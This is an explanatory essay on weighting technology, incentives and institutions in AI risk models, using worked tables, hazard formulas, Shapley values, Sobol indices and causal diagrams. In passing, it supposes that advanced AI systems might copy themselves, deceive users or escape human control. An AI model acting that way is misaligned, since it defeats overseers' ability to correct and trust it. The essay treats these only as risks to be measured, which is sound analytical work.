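# Weighting technology, incentives and institutions as causes in AI risk models

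## What AI risk models contain and why their weights are disputed

An AI risk model is a structured account of how artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm, with a number for each step or cause. A multi-factor model combines several kinds of cause: the technology, the commercial and strategic pressures on the people who build it, the laws that bind them, and the conventions they follow voluntarily. Each cause included as a variable is called a factor. A weight is a number for how much a factor counts towards the risk, and readers can interpret it only if the modeller says what it measures.

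The basic technique of AI risk modeling comes from nuclear engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall figure. Engineers could do this because they could list most of the ways a reactor fails. Nobody has such a list for general-purpose AI systems, and the field has no agreed method. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to set out what remains unsolved. They point out that the European Union's AI Act, a Californian statute and a set of company pledges all call for assessments of systemic risk but largely leave the method open.

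### What the models are for

The most obvious use of a risk model is to estimate a probability, such as the chance of a catastrophe within ten years. A regulator setting a limit on tolerable risk needs such an estimate, and needs it to err on the high side. But a model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, and Jackson and colleagues took the workshop discussion to suggest that many current methods may give lower bounds.

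Ranking interventions requires less accuracy from a model than estimating damage does. Two models can give very different estimates of expected annual damage and still rank the same safeguard above another. Someone with a fixed budget may need only that ranking.

A model can also help two people find where they disagree. For example, two people might both think there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a dangerous system, and a 50 per cent chance that the builder then deploys it. One puts the chance that nobody regains control after that at 20 per cent, and the other puts it at 80 per cent. Their estimates of the overall risk are therefore 5 and 20 per cent. The whole difference comes from the third estimate, so they only need to discuss that one.

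### The factors

These models include two technological factors. The first is **compute**, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

**Algorithmic efficiency** is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it by the training time a model needs to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year. They acknowledge that this measure is narrow, since a fuller one would also cover performance on practical tasks and whether the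 gains depend on scale.

**Incentives** are the commercial or strategic gains and losses that actors expect from their choices. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week, and a developer that falls behind risks losing its share of them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe the resulting pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing. They class this pressure as an amplifier, meaning that it makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

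**Institutions** are laws, regulators, treaties and formal company rules, together with the means of enforcing them. For example, California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, requires frontier developers to assess and publish their "catastrophic" risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

**Norms** are shared expectations about acceptable conduct that nobody formally enforces. One norm in 2026 is that frontier AI companies publish a document on how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated such a document in 2025, and add that most risk management remains voluntary.

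These factors overlap. A company's safety document counts as an institution once the company adopts it as a binding rule, but the expectation that a serious developer will have one is still a norm. A few jurisdictions are now writing such practices into law. Compute and incentives also overlap, since the data centres exist because investors expect a return on them. A modeller who counts the data centres under compute and the investors' expectations under incentives may count the same causal chain twice.

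### Three forms of model

The simplest AI risk models multiply probabilities. The modeller lists a series of conditions, estimates the chance of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the estimates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied six such numbers, including one for the strength of the incentives to build the systems in question. He got about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10 per cent a year later. Much of the value of this kind of model is that it is easy to read and criticise. However, it doesn't represent when events happen, and the modeller has to account for any link between the conditions in the estimates.

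A network of linked variables shows the links between causes explicitly. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), for example, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in software that can take probability estimates. In the most common kind of network, the Bayesian network, each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables feeding into it. If a serious accident depends on whether capability is high or low and whether regulation is strict or lax, the table needs four numbers. With ten two-valued causes, it needs 1,024, and someone has to supply them all. Standard Bayesian networks also forbid loops, so they cannot directly represent a cause that acts on itself through other variables.

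The remaining form is a system that evolves over time. The modeller writes a rule for how fast each variable changes, given the current values of the others, and runs the rules forward. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which covers progress in AI but not the harm from it, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Such a system can contain loops, delays and responses, but it needs more assumptions than a product or a network does. Two of the researchers describe their estimates of the model's parameters as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note published by METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation where they work.

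Whatever form the model takes, the modeller has to decide which factors are **exogenous**, with values set in advance, and which are **endogenous**, with values determined by other variables in the model. Cunningham and colleagues begin with a fixed amount of training compute, which makes compute exogenous. In an extension, AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute, which makes compute endogenous. Both versions describe the same world, so the label reflects the modeller's choice. That choice affects the weights, because if compute is fixed in advance, the model can't be used to assign any weight to the forces that drive it.

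### From hazard to probability

Models that cover a span of time usually express danger as a **hazard**, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.02 per year means that a civilisation that has survived so far has roughly a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in the coming year. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the standard conversion from hazard to probability.

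Over a very short time dt, the chance of catastrophe is the hazard multiplied by dt, and the chance of getting through is one minus that. To survive a long period, a civilisation has to get through every short interval in it, so the chances multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the **cumulative hazard**: the area under the curve of hazard against time. The probability of catastrophe over the period is whatever is left:

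P = 1 − exp(−H)

If H = 1.39, then exp(−1.39) = 0.25, and P = 75 per cent.

Unlike the probability P, the cumulative hazard H has no upper limit and can be added across periods, which makes it convenient. If two decades each have an H of 0.695, each carries a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their hazards sum to 1.39, and the chance of catastrophe over both decades is 75 per cent, not 100. The two measures nearly agree when the risk is small (a probability of 5 per cent corresponds to an H of 0.051), but the difference matters at the levels some forecasters give for AI.

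As Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress, the formula also implies that if the hazard settles at any constant level above zero, H keeps growing and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Long-run survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough for H to stay finite.

### The dispute over weights

Some people hold that technology and competition largely fix the outcome. Strong versions of this view are called technological determinism. Capability makes large harms possible, and advances that improve a system's programming ability may also help it copy itself or deceive its users. Competition makes it hard to hold back, because a cautious developer loses ground to a less cautious one. Its restraint therefore affects who builds the system but has little effect on whether it gets built. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their first model a single driver of hazard, which they call "technology"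 in deference to the view that technological developments are the main cause of changes in the hazard. But their term covers vaccines and disease detection as well as dangerous inventions, so the model lends little support to the narrower claim that compute or AI capability decides everything.

Others give more weight to institutions and social choices. On this view, competition takes place under rules, and liability, licensing or a treaty can change competitors' incentives. In their second model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner give up some consumption for safety. The hazard can then rise for a while and later fall, even if every technological advance is dangerous in itself, because a richer society will spend more on protecting itself. A revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), keeps this mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that political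 and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially, even if the technical conditions for runaway progress hold. These arguments establish that institutions could matter a great deal, but not that they do now. The planner in the model is also much more competent than any government with a mostly voluntary safety regime.

A third group thinks the question is badly posed because the causes act through one another. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on the engineering discipline of system safety to argue that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. An accurate facial recognition system does harm when used maliciously because it works well. A fallible weather model does little harm in aviation, because pilots train for sudden changes and fresh measurements correct the forecast. Dobbe thinks that asking how much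 of the safety comes from the model and how much from the pilots misunderstands what safety is.

An example that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for another purpose shows the difficulty precisely. The hazard is A × x, where A stands for technology and grows over time t as (1 + t)^k, and x stands for protective policies and tools and shrinks as (1 + t)^−2. For k below 1, the cumulative hazard H over all future time is 1/(1 − k). With an illustrative k of 0.5, H is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 86 per cent.

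That 14 per cent depends on both policy and the pace of technology. Removing the protective measures keeps x at 1 and makes H infinite, so by this test survival depends entirely on policy. Restoring them but letting technology grow faster, with k at 1.2, also makes H infinite, so by the same test survival depends entirely on the pace of technology. Both calculations are correct, and no division of the outcome into percentages is consistent with both.

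The sceptics are right that the share of the risk due to technology may have no single value. Weights can still help someone choose between interventions, because they can be used to estimate how much a specific change would reduce the risk. For example, if k falls from 0.5 to 0 while x follows the same path, H drops from 2 to 1 and the probability of catastrophe drops from 86 to 63 per cent.

Researchers will not be able to settle the rest of the dispute with data soon, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and there is no record to check a model against. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified", and most describe a fixed moment in which attackers and defenders do not adapt. Dropping the independence assumption can require many more estimates. Five parameters have ten pairs that might move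 together, ten parameters have forty-five, and modellers have little evidence for estimating each link they add.

Someone who builds such a model, or has to judge one, therefore has five tasks, and the order matters:

1. Define the weight. Say which change in which factor the number refers to, and whether it measures an effect on H, on P or on something else.
2. Draw the causes, including the routes by which one factor acts through another, so that the same influence does not count twice.
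3. Test for independence before multiplying anything.
4. Model the loops and responses. Capability may pay for more compute, rivals may react to one another, and governments may tighten the rules when danger becomes visible.
5. Estimate the effects. This comes last because evidence about, say, a regulation can fix a number in the model only after the earlier steps have settled what that number stands for.

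## Deciding what a weight measures

There can be several correct answers to how much a cause matters, even within one model. The example below has two factors, compute and institutions, each at one of two levels. The entries are invented probabilities of catastrophe over a fixed period.

| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 1% | 3% |
| High compute | 4% | 20% |

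Two people can accept all four numbers and still give compute very different weights, because they have different changes in mind.

### Removing a cause and adding one

Suppose the world is in the 20 per cent cell, with high compute and weak institutions. Lowering compute cuts the risk to 3 per cent, a drop of 17 percentage points. Strengthening institutions cuts it to 4 per cent, a drop of 16. These are the weights to use when the danger is already here and the budget covers one safeguard. They can be used directly to compare costs. If lowering compute costs twice as much as strengthening institutions, it removes 8.5 points for the same money that would remove 16 if spent on institutions.

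The two weights sum to 33 points, although the risk is only 19 points higher than in the safest cell. The sum is larger because most of the danger in this model requires both high compute and weak institutions, so removing either one removes that danger, and both weights count it. Adding the weights therefore overstates how much both safeguards together would reduce the risk. Once institutions are strong, the risk is 4 per cent, and lowering compute removes only 3 points more.

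Starting from the safest cell gives much smaller weights. Raising compute alone adds 3 points, and weakening institutions alone adds 2. Doing both adds 19, so 14 points appear only when the two changes come together. This is the interaction:

20 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 14

A government deciding whether to approve a wave of data centres should use the 3-point increase if its regulators are strong and it is confident they will stay strong. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that they will be weak, the expected increase is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 17, or 6.5 points. If its regulators are already weak, it should use the 17-point increase.

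### Weights that have to add up

Some decisions require shares that sum to the total. Suppose a company built the extra compute, a government dismantled the regulator, and a court must divide a fixed bill for the added risk between them. Charging them for 17 and 16 points would collect more than the bill, while charging for 3 and 2 would collect less.

The **Shapley value** is a standard way to get such shares. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. It averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Compute adds 3 points if it rises before institutions weaken and 17 if it rises after, so its share is the average, 10. Weaker institutions add 2 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, so their share is 9. The two shares sum to the total increase of 19 points.

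With two factors, each factor always gets its stand-alone effect plus half the interaction, which here gives 3 + 7 and 2 + 7. The equal split is a convention about fairness, since nothing in the table assigns 7 of the 14 interaction points to compute. A court might reasonably reject it if the government dismantled the regulator knowing that the data centres were already running.

Shapley shares are a poor guide to interventions, because no single change in the table moves the risk by 10 points or by 9. They also depend on how finely the modeller divides the causes. Suppose high compute requires both chips and electricity, and neither has any effect without the other. If the modeller lists them as separate factors, averaging over the six possible orders gives chips 6.2 points, electricity 6.2 and institutions 6.7. The share for institutions has dropped from 9 to 6.7 only because the modeller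 split compute in two. The removal weight for institutions stays the same, since strengthening them still takes the risk from 20 to 4 per cent. The same caution applies when researchers use Shapley values to divide past progress in AI between compute and algorithms.

### Causal strength as a difference between two cases

Historians have argued about weights for much longer than AI risk modellers have. They ask, for instance, whether Rome fell more because of invasions or because of internal decay. The philosopher Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, worked out what such a claim has to mean before anyone can test it. He defines the strength of a cause C as a difference:

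strength of C = E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

C1 is the actual level of the cause, and C0 is the alternative level it is compared with. W is the set of background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. E is the resulting level of the effect, or its probability if the effect either happens or doesn't. The 17 points for compute are a causal strength in this sense, with high compute as C1, low compute as C0 and weak institutions as part of W.

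Holding W constant prevents the weight from including the influence of other causes. In Northcott's example, the London cholera epidemic of 1849, infection was rarer on higher ground. Altitude was still a weak cause, because dirty water was also rarer there. Measuring altitude's weight requires comparing high and low ground with equally dirty water, and the raw figures didn't include that comparison.

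The choice of contrast can change a weight just as much. Suppose the risk with weak institutions is 15 per cent (another invented number) at an intermediate level of compute. High compute adds 5 points compared with that level, not 17. It accounts for all 20 points compared with a world without computers, but that figure doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

On this definition, several causes can each account for most of the same effect. Northcott illustrates this with the Nazis' rise to power, using made-up probabilities. He puts the chance of a Nazi government at 0.8 when mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism are all present. Without mass unemployment it falls to 0.1, without the charisma to 0.2, and without the anti-Semitism to 0.3. The strengths are therefore 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.8. Any one of the three alone gives a chance of 0.05.

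These strengths depend on the order in which the causes are removed. Once unemployment is gone, for example, removing anti-Semitism makes little further difference. Northcott accepts this and concludes that each cause has many strengths, one for each background. In the risk table, compute has a strength of 17 when institutions are weak and 3 when they are strong, and neither figure is more fundamental.

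Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, calls it a mistake to assume that there is a fixed total of causal credit to divide. That counts against Shapley shares as a description of how causes work, though a court with a fixed bill to divide could still use them. He also rejects crediting each cause with its stand-alone effect and assigning the rest to interaction, partly because the result depends on which causes the analyst lists. If compute is listed as chips and electricity, neither adds anything alone, so the 3 points credited to compute move to interaction, which grows from 14 points to 17.

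The size of a cause, measured in its own units, is also a bad guide to its strength. On Northcott's reading of the battle of Waterloo, neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Removing either army turns victory into defeat, so their strengths are equal. This would be true even if the British had ten times as many men. The same problem arises when modellers compare factors in dollars. A regulator's budget may be a tiny fraction of what companies spend on data centres, but we can't tell from that ratio which of the two would change the risk more.

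### Underlying and proximate causes

Northcott thinks a cause's position in a chain doesn't determine how strong it is. Suppose the first link raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.2, and a later link raises it from 0.2 to 0.7. The later link is stronger, and swapping the two increases would make the earlier one stronger. People often assume instead that the cause furthest back matters most. In arguments about AI, that cause is usually compute or competition, so a weak regulator or a careless release looks like a symptom.

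The historian A. H. M. Jones gave barbarian invasions priority over internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall, partly because the invasions had helped to cause the decay. Northcott replies that the definition already reflects this asymmetry. The effects of the earlier cause belong to the background when someone calculates the strength of the later one, while the later cause does not belong to the background of the earlier one. But either cause can still come out ahead. (Whether compute's own weight should include the changes it brings about in institutions is a separate question, and the answer depends on the arrows between them.)

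A related argument holds that deep structures matter most because they limit what anyone can choose. Northcott adapts an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober and two co-authors. A government has 30 possible policies, 5 radical and 25 conventional, and the threat of an investment strike rules out the radical ones. A minister picks one of the remaining 25. The threat explains why the policy is conventional rather than radical, and the minister's preferences explain why it is this one of the 25 rather than another. Similarly, technology could set the limits within which regulators act, and the regulators' choice could still explain most of the difference between a 4 per cent risk and a 20 per cent one.

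The outcome therefore needs a contrast, just as the cause does. Northcott's 2012 chapter measures how well a cause explains one outcome rather than another by adding the probability of the actual outcome given the actual cause to the probability of the alternative outcome given the alternative cause. A complete explanation scores 2, and an irrelevant cause usually scores 1. He applies this to the bombing of Hiroshima, again with illustrative numbers. The good weather scores 1.9 and Japan's reluctance to surrender scores 1.1 as explanations of why the bombing happened on 6 August 1945 rather than a few days later. The ranking reverses when the question is why it happened in 1945 rather than in a later year.

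The time horizon matters in the same way for AI risk. A cap on compute might delay a catastrophe by ten years without making it less likely in the long run. The cap would then have a large weight if the outcome is a catastrophe within ten years, and a weight near zero if the outcome is a catastrophe within two centuries. People who disagree about the value of such a cap may only be using different time horizons.

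### Whether interacting causes have shares at all

Northcott thinks that interaction poses no special difficulty for causal weights, but the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought it made them impossible. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), he asks the reader to imagine two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense as a measure of who did more. He concludes that nobody can assign quantities to the causes of a single event when the causes interact.

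*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, dating from 1988) begins with a case where apportioning works. In classical physics, we can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. The forces add, so gravity contributes the same amount whatever the charge. We have no similar law for the risk that weak institutions produce on their own, whatever the level of compute.

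The risk table would be like the physics if its worst cell were 6 per cent instead of 20. High compute would then add 3 points in both columns, and weak institutions would add 2 points in both rows. Removing a cause, adding it and averaging over orders would all give weights of 3 and 2. The methods disagree on the actual table only because the interaction between the causes adds the other 14 points.

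Lewontin and Northcott disagree less than they seem to. Lewontin denies that interacting causes have shares of a total, and Northcott's strengths are not shares. If a wall needs both bricks and mortar, removing either leaves no wall, so by Northcott's definition each has a strength of one whole wall. I think Northcott is right that interacting causes can be given numbers, and Lewontin is right that those numbers shouldn't be presented as percentages of responsibility.

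Lewontin mainly criticizes the analysis of variance, a statistical technique that divides a trait's variance in a population (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts due to genes, environment and their interaction. He objects that the result is local, meaning that it depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population. A gene with a powerful effect contributes no variance if everyone carries the same version. Even when genes account for all of a trait's variation, a heritability of 1, a simple change in the environment can alter the trait completely. Lewontin notes that doctors could not otherwise treat inborn disorders of metabolism.

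Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. The two-by-two risk table is the equivalent for a risk model. Readers can use the full table to compute whichever weight their decision needs, but they cannot recover the table from a single published percentage. Lewontin also warns that data from a narrow range of conditions usually understate interaction. A researcher who had observed only countries with strong institutions would find that high compute adds 3 points, and would see no sign of the 17 points it adds where institutions are weak.

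Northcott extends this critique, arguing that the analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors. A breeder who knows that crop varieties differ in yield from place to place still doesn't know which property of the soil is responsible. The same objection applies to "weak institutions". The 16 points are the effect of moving between two labelled categories, and a legislator would still need to know whether the licences, the inspectors or the fines produce the difference.

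### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "factor" more narrowly than most risk modellers. According to the wiki entry *Existential risk factor*, which draws on his book *The Precipice* (2020), an **existential risk factor** increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, while an existential security factor decreases it. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

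This definition gives the direction of an effect but not its size. If the catastrophe in the risk table is existential, high compute is a risk factor in both columns and strong institutions are a security factor in both rows. Secrecy about research, by contrast, might raise the risk where it hides dangerous work from regulators and lower it where it keeps dangerous methods from terrorists. Whether secrecy counts as a risk factor would then depend on the background conditions, as the size of its effect does.

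Ord's leading example is war between great powers. He thinks it could contribute as much existential risk as all natural risks combined, or more, and he likes the measure because the percentage for a risk factor can be compared directly with the percentage for a risk. The figure is most naturally read as a removal weight, meaning how far total existential risk would fall if the prospect of great-power war disappeared. Adding it to the figures for engineered pandemics or AI would count part of war's contribution twice, because war matters largely by making those catastrophes more likely.

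### Effect size and share of uncertainty

All the weights so far measure effects. A modeller who isn't sure which cell of the table describes the world may want to know something different: which factor is responsible for most of the uncertainty in the forecast. **Sobol indices**, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, answer that question. For an output Y and an input X, the first-order index is

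S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output once X is known, so the index is the share of the variance that learning X would remove on average.

Suppose someone thinks high and low compute are equally likely, strong and weak institutions are equally likely, and the two factors are independent. Each of the four cells then has a probability of one quarter. The mean risk is 7 per cent, and the variance is the average of the squared deviations 36, 16, 9 and 169, which is 57.5. The average risk is 2 per cent with low compute and 12 per cent with high compute. Each is 5 points from the mean, so their variance is 25 and the index for compute is 25 / 57.5, or 43 per cent. The averages for strong and weak institutions are 2.5 and 11.5 per cent, so their variance is 20.25 and the index for institutions is 35 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent comes from the interaction.

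The total index for an input also includes every interaction that involves it. After rounding, it is 65 per cent for compute and 57 per cent for institutions. These sum to more than 100 per cent because both include the interaction. If an input's total index is close to zero, fixing that input at any plausible value would barely change the spread of the forecast.

Suppose that satellite images and sales records make it 99 per cent certain that compute is high, while institutions remain equally likely to be weak or strong. The index for compute drops from 43 per cent to below 2, and the index for institutions rises to 98. Compute is as dangerous as before, since lowering it would still remove 17 points if institutions are weak and 3 if they are strong. Its index is near zero because its level is almost certain. With complete certainty, both its first-order index and its total index would be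 zero.

Using a Sobol index to decide what to regulate therefore repeats the mistake that Lewontin found in arguments from heritability. The index is still useful for planning research. In the coin-toss case, learning the level of compute would reduce the variance from 57.5 to 32.5 on average. Learning that compute is low would reduce it to 1, but learning that compute is high would raise it to 64, since the risk could then be either 4 or 20 per cent. Lewontin noted that in genetics, too, holding one source of variation fixed can increase the total variation.

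A high index also doesn't guarantee that the research is worth funding. If a government would cap compute whatever it learned about institutions, studying them further cannot improve that decision, however much it narrows the forecast.

### When the inputs are correlated

Variance divides cleanly between the inputs only if they are independent. Compute and institutions may well be correlated, for instance because a government that wants to win a technological race subsidises data centres and relaxes the rules. Suppose each factor keeps its even odds and the risk table stays the same, but high compute comes with weak institutions 80 per cent of the time, and low compute with strong institutions 80 per cent of the time.

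| Beliefs about the two factors | First-order: compute | First-order: institutions | Total: compute | Total: institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, independent | 43% | 35% | 65% | 57% |
| Compute 99% likely to be high, independent | 2% | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Even odds, usually moving together | 74% | 70% | 30% | 26% |

In the last row, the first-order indices sum to 144 per cent, so they can't be shares of a whole. Learning the level of compute now also reveals a lot about institutions, so compute's first-order index counts the effects of both. The total indices, computed as the variance that remains once the other factor is known, have fallen below the first-order ones. This can't happen with independent inputs, where the total index includes everything in the first-order index.

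The inflation can give weight to a factor that has no effect on the risk. If the risk depended on institutions alone, compute would still have a first-order index of 36 per cent under these correlations, because it is correlated with the state of the institutions. Compute would help forecast the risk, but capping it would not reduce the risk.

Averaging over orders, as the Shapley value does, makes the shares sum to 100 per cent again. It gives compute 52 per cent and institutions 48 in the last row of the table. But it doesn't solve the problem, because the factor with no effect would still receive 18 per cent. Software that assumes the inputs are independent hides the problem, because half the combinations it samples are ones the modeller thinks are uncommon. A sounder approach is to add a separate variable for whatever makes the inputs move together, such as the government's wish to win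 the race.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

A sceptic could say that the weights are arbitrary, since one table has produced 17, 10 and 3 for compute, along with a percentage that fell from 43 to 2 without any change in the danger. An AI company could accurately quote the 3 and a campaigner the 17.

Northcott replies in the 2008 paper that weights are relational but not subjective. A town has a compass bearing only from some starting point, but once we name that point, the bearing is a matter of fact. The choice of cause, effect and contrast reflects someone's interests. For example, a person assessing the sanctions on Iraq might compare them with milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or military action. But once the analyst has fixed those choices and the background, the cause's strength has one correct value. Two analysts who chose differently may both be right, because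 they have answered different questions.

I think this reply succeeds, and it also shows how to deal with the company and the campaigner. "Compute accounts for 17 points" is incomplete, but others can check the claim that, with institutions weak, lowering compute from high to low would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20 to 3 per cent. Stating the condition also makes it clear that the company's 3 points apply only where institutions are strong. If the company and the campaigner agree on which decision they are discussing and on the current state of the institutions, they can no longer choose whichever number they like.

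The reply helps less with the entries in the table. Every causal strength depends on a counterfactual value, the level the effect would have had if the cause had been different. Northcott stresses that this value can be objective and still be very hard to find. Probabilities for one-off events also depend on which past cases count as similar. A thin man with healthy habits may have a low chance of cancer when grouped with people who share those traits, but a high chance when grouped with men who have a family history of it. Northcott admits that his account assumes objective probabilities for single cases, and he answers that much of science does too.

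That answer is weaker for AI catastrophe than for most of science, since there are no past cases to choose between. A modeller can state the contrast and the measure exactly and still have little basis for assigning the worst cell 20 per cent rather than 5. If that cell were 5 per cent, lowering compute would remove 2 percentage points and strengthening institutions would remove 1.

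## Drawing the causal diagram

To measure how much a factor matters, a modeller changes it while holding the background constant. But part of the background may respond to the change. If stronger institutions reduce the amount of compute, a modeller who holds compute constant leaves out part of the effect of institutions. A **causal diagram** shows which variables respond to which. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

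### Building the diagram

1. Choose the outcome and give it a time limit. "AI risk" is too vague. "An AI catastrophe that kills more than a million people before 2040" is better, because observers could agree afterwards on whether it had happened.
2. Choose variables that someone could change separately. Chips and electricity can be two variables, since a government can restrict one and leave the other alone. "Competitive pressure" and "the incentive to release early" may be two names for the same thing. If nobody can describe an event that would change one and not the other, they should be a single variable.
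3. Draw the arrows. For each pair of variables, ask whether changing one would change the other if everything else in the diagram stayed the same. Leaving an arrow out is a bigger commitment than drawing it. An arrow can turn out to be weak, but a missing arrow fixes the effect at exactly zero.
4. Mark the mediators and common causes. A **mediator** is a variable through which one factor affects another, as compute does when export controls reduce it. A **common cause** influences two variables and so makes them move together. The government's wish to win the race, which made compute and institutions move together in the earlier example, is a common cause. It belongs in the diagram even if nobody has measured it.
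5. Give every variable a date.

Giving each variable a date makes feedback loops manageable. More compute makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems earn more revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. Without dates, these arrows form a loop, which a standard Bayesian network can't represent. With dates, compute in 2027 raises capability and revenue in 2028, and that revenue pays for compute in 2029. The loop becomes a chain because no variable affects its own past. The diagram doesn't show how strongly the feedback amplifies growth, so that has to be calculated separately.

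### Direct and total effects

This example has three variables: the strength of institutions, the amount of compute, and a risk score. The numbers are illustrative. Each extra unit of institutional strength cuts compute by 0.6 units, perhaps because licences limit the size of data centres. Each unit of compute adds 0.5 to the risk score. Each extra unit of institutional strength also lowers the score directly by 0.2, apart from its effect through compute, perhaps because inspectors catch dangerous systems before release.

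When effects are constant like this, the effect along a route is the product of its arrows, and the effects of separate routes add up:

total effect = (−0.6 × 0.5) + (−0.2) = −0.5

The **total effect** is the change in the score when institutions get stronger and everything downstream responds. The **direct effect** is the change when compute stays the same, so a model that holds compute fixed gives only −0.2. The remaining −0.3 goes through compute, the mediator. An effect is direct only relative to a particular diagram. If the modeller adds a variable for inspections, the −0.2 may turn out to go through inspections.

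A legislature considering a licensing law needs the total effect, because developers will build less once the law is in force. If something else, such as a treaty, already fixes the amount of compute, it needs the direct effect, because the law can't reduce compute any further and lowers the score by only 0.2. If developers respond to the law by moving data centres abroad, worldwide compute might fall by 0.2 units instead of 0.6, and the total effect would be −0.3.

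Total and direct effects are easy to confuse when fitting a model to all the factors at once. With enough good data from this example, a fit of risk to compute and institutions would give 0.5 for compute and −0.2 for institutions. The 0.5 is the total effect of compute, which has no mediator in this diagram, but the −0.2 is only the direct effect of institutions. Comparing these numbers makes compute seem to matter two and a half times as much, even though the two factors have total effects of the same size.

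A modeller who wants the weight of compute is right to hold institutions fixed, because institutions are a common cause of compute and risk. Places with weak institutions have more compute, and they are also riskier for reasons other than compute. If institutions and the other influences on compute vary independently, each with a variance of 1, a comparison that ignores institutions would give compute a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.5.

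When causes interact, there is more than one way to divide the total effect into direct and indirect parts. In the risk table used earlier, the direct effect of stronger institutions is 16 points if compute is high and 2 if it is low. If stronger institutions also reduce compute from high to low, the risk falls from 20 to 1 per cent, a total effect of 19 points. The part that goes through compute is then either 3 or 17 points, depending on whether the modeller held compute high or low when measuring the direct effect. The total is the safer number to publish because it doesn't depend on that choice.

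Sometimes the modeller should hold a factor fixed at one date and let it vary at another. Suppose the owners of large data centres lobby against regulation, so that compute in 2027 weakens institutions in 2028, and those institutions then affect compute in 2029. Compute in 2027 is a common cause of institutions in 2028 and compute in 2029, and compute in 2029 is a mediator. To find the total effect of institutions in 2028, the modeller has to hold 2027 compute fixed and let 2029 compute respond, which requires a separate compute variable for each year.

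### Three common errors

Double counting often starts when two people make correct but overlapping claims. Suppose that one unit of race pressure, meaning the fear of falling behind a rival, adds 0.1 to the risk score because companies hurry their safety tests. It also weakens institutions by 0.4 units, because governments relax the rules to help their own companies. Each unit of institutional strength lost adds 0.5 to the risk score, so this route adds 0.2, and the total effect of race pressure is 0.3.

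Suppose one expert estimates that the incentive to race adds 0.3 to the risk, and another estimates that the resulting failure of institutions adds 0.2. A modeller who enters both numbers under separate headings gets a total of 0.5, which counts the 0.2 twice because the 0.3 already includes it. The model can use either the 0.3 or its two parts, 0.2 through institutions and 0.1 by the other route. Risk from institutions weakening for reasons unrelated to the race, such as a budget cut, belongs in a separate entry.

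Another mistake is to treat an underlying cause and its mediator as competing explanations. If export controls reduce compute and the risk falls, one analyst may credit the controls and another the shortage of chips. These explanations are compatible, since the controls worked by causing the shortage. If export controls act only through compute, a study that holds compute fixed will find that they have no effect. If a government repealed the controls because of that study, compute would rise again, and so would the risk.

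The last error is selecting cases by a **common effect**, a variable that two others both influence. Suppose high and low compute are equally common among countries, as are strong and weak institutions, and the two factors are unrelated. A country has a serious AI incident if its compute is high or its institutions are weak. A researcher who studies only the countries with incidents will find that every low-compute country has weak institutions, but only half the high-compute countries do. Higher compute will seem to be associated with stronger institutions, but only because the researcher left out the countries with low compute and strong institutions, which had no incidents.

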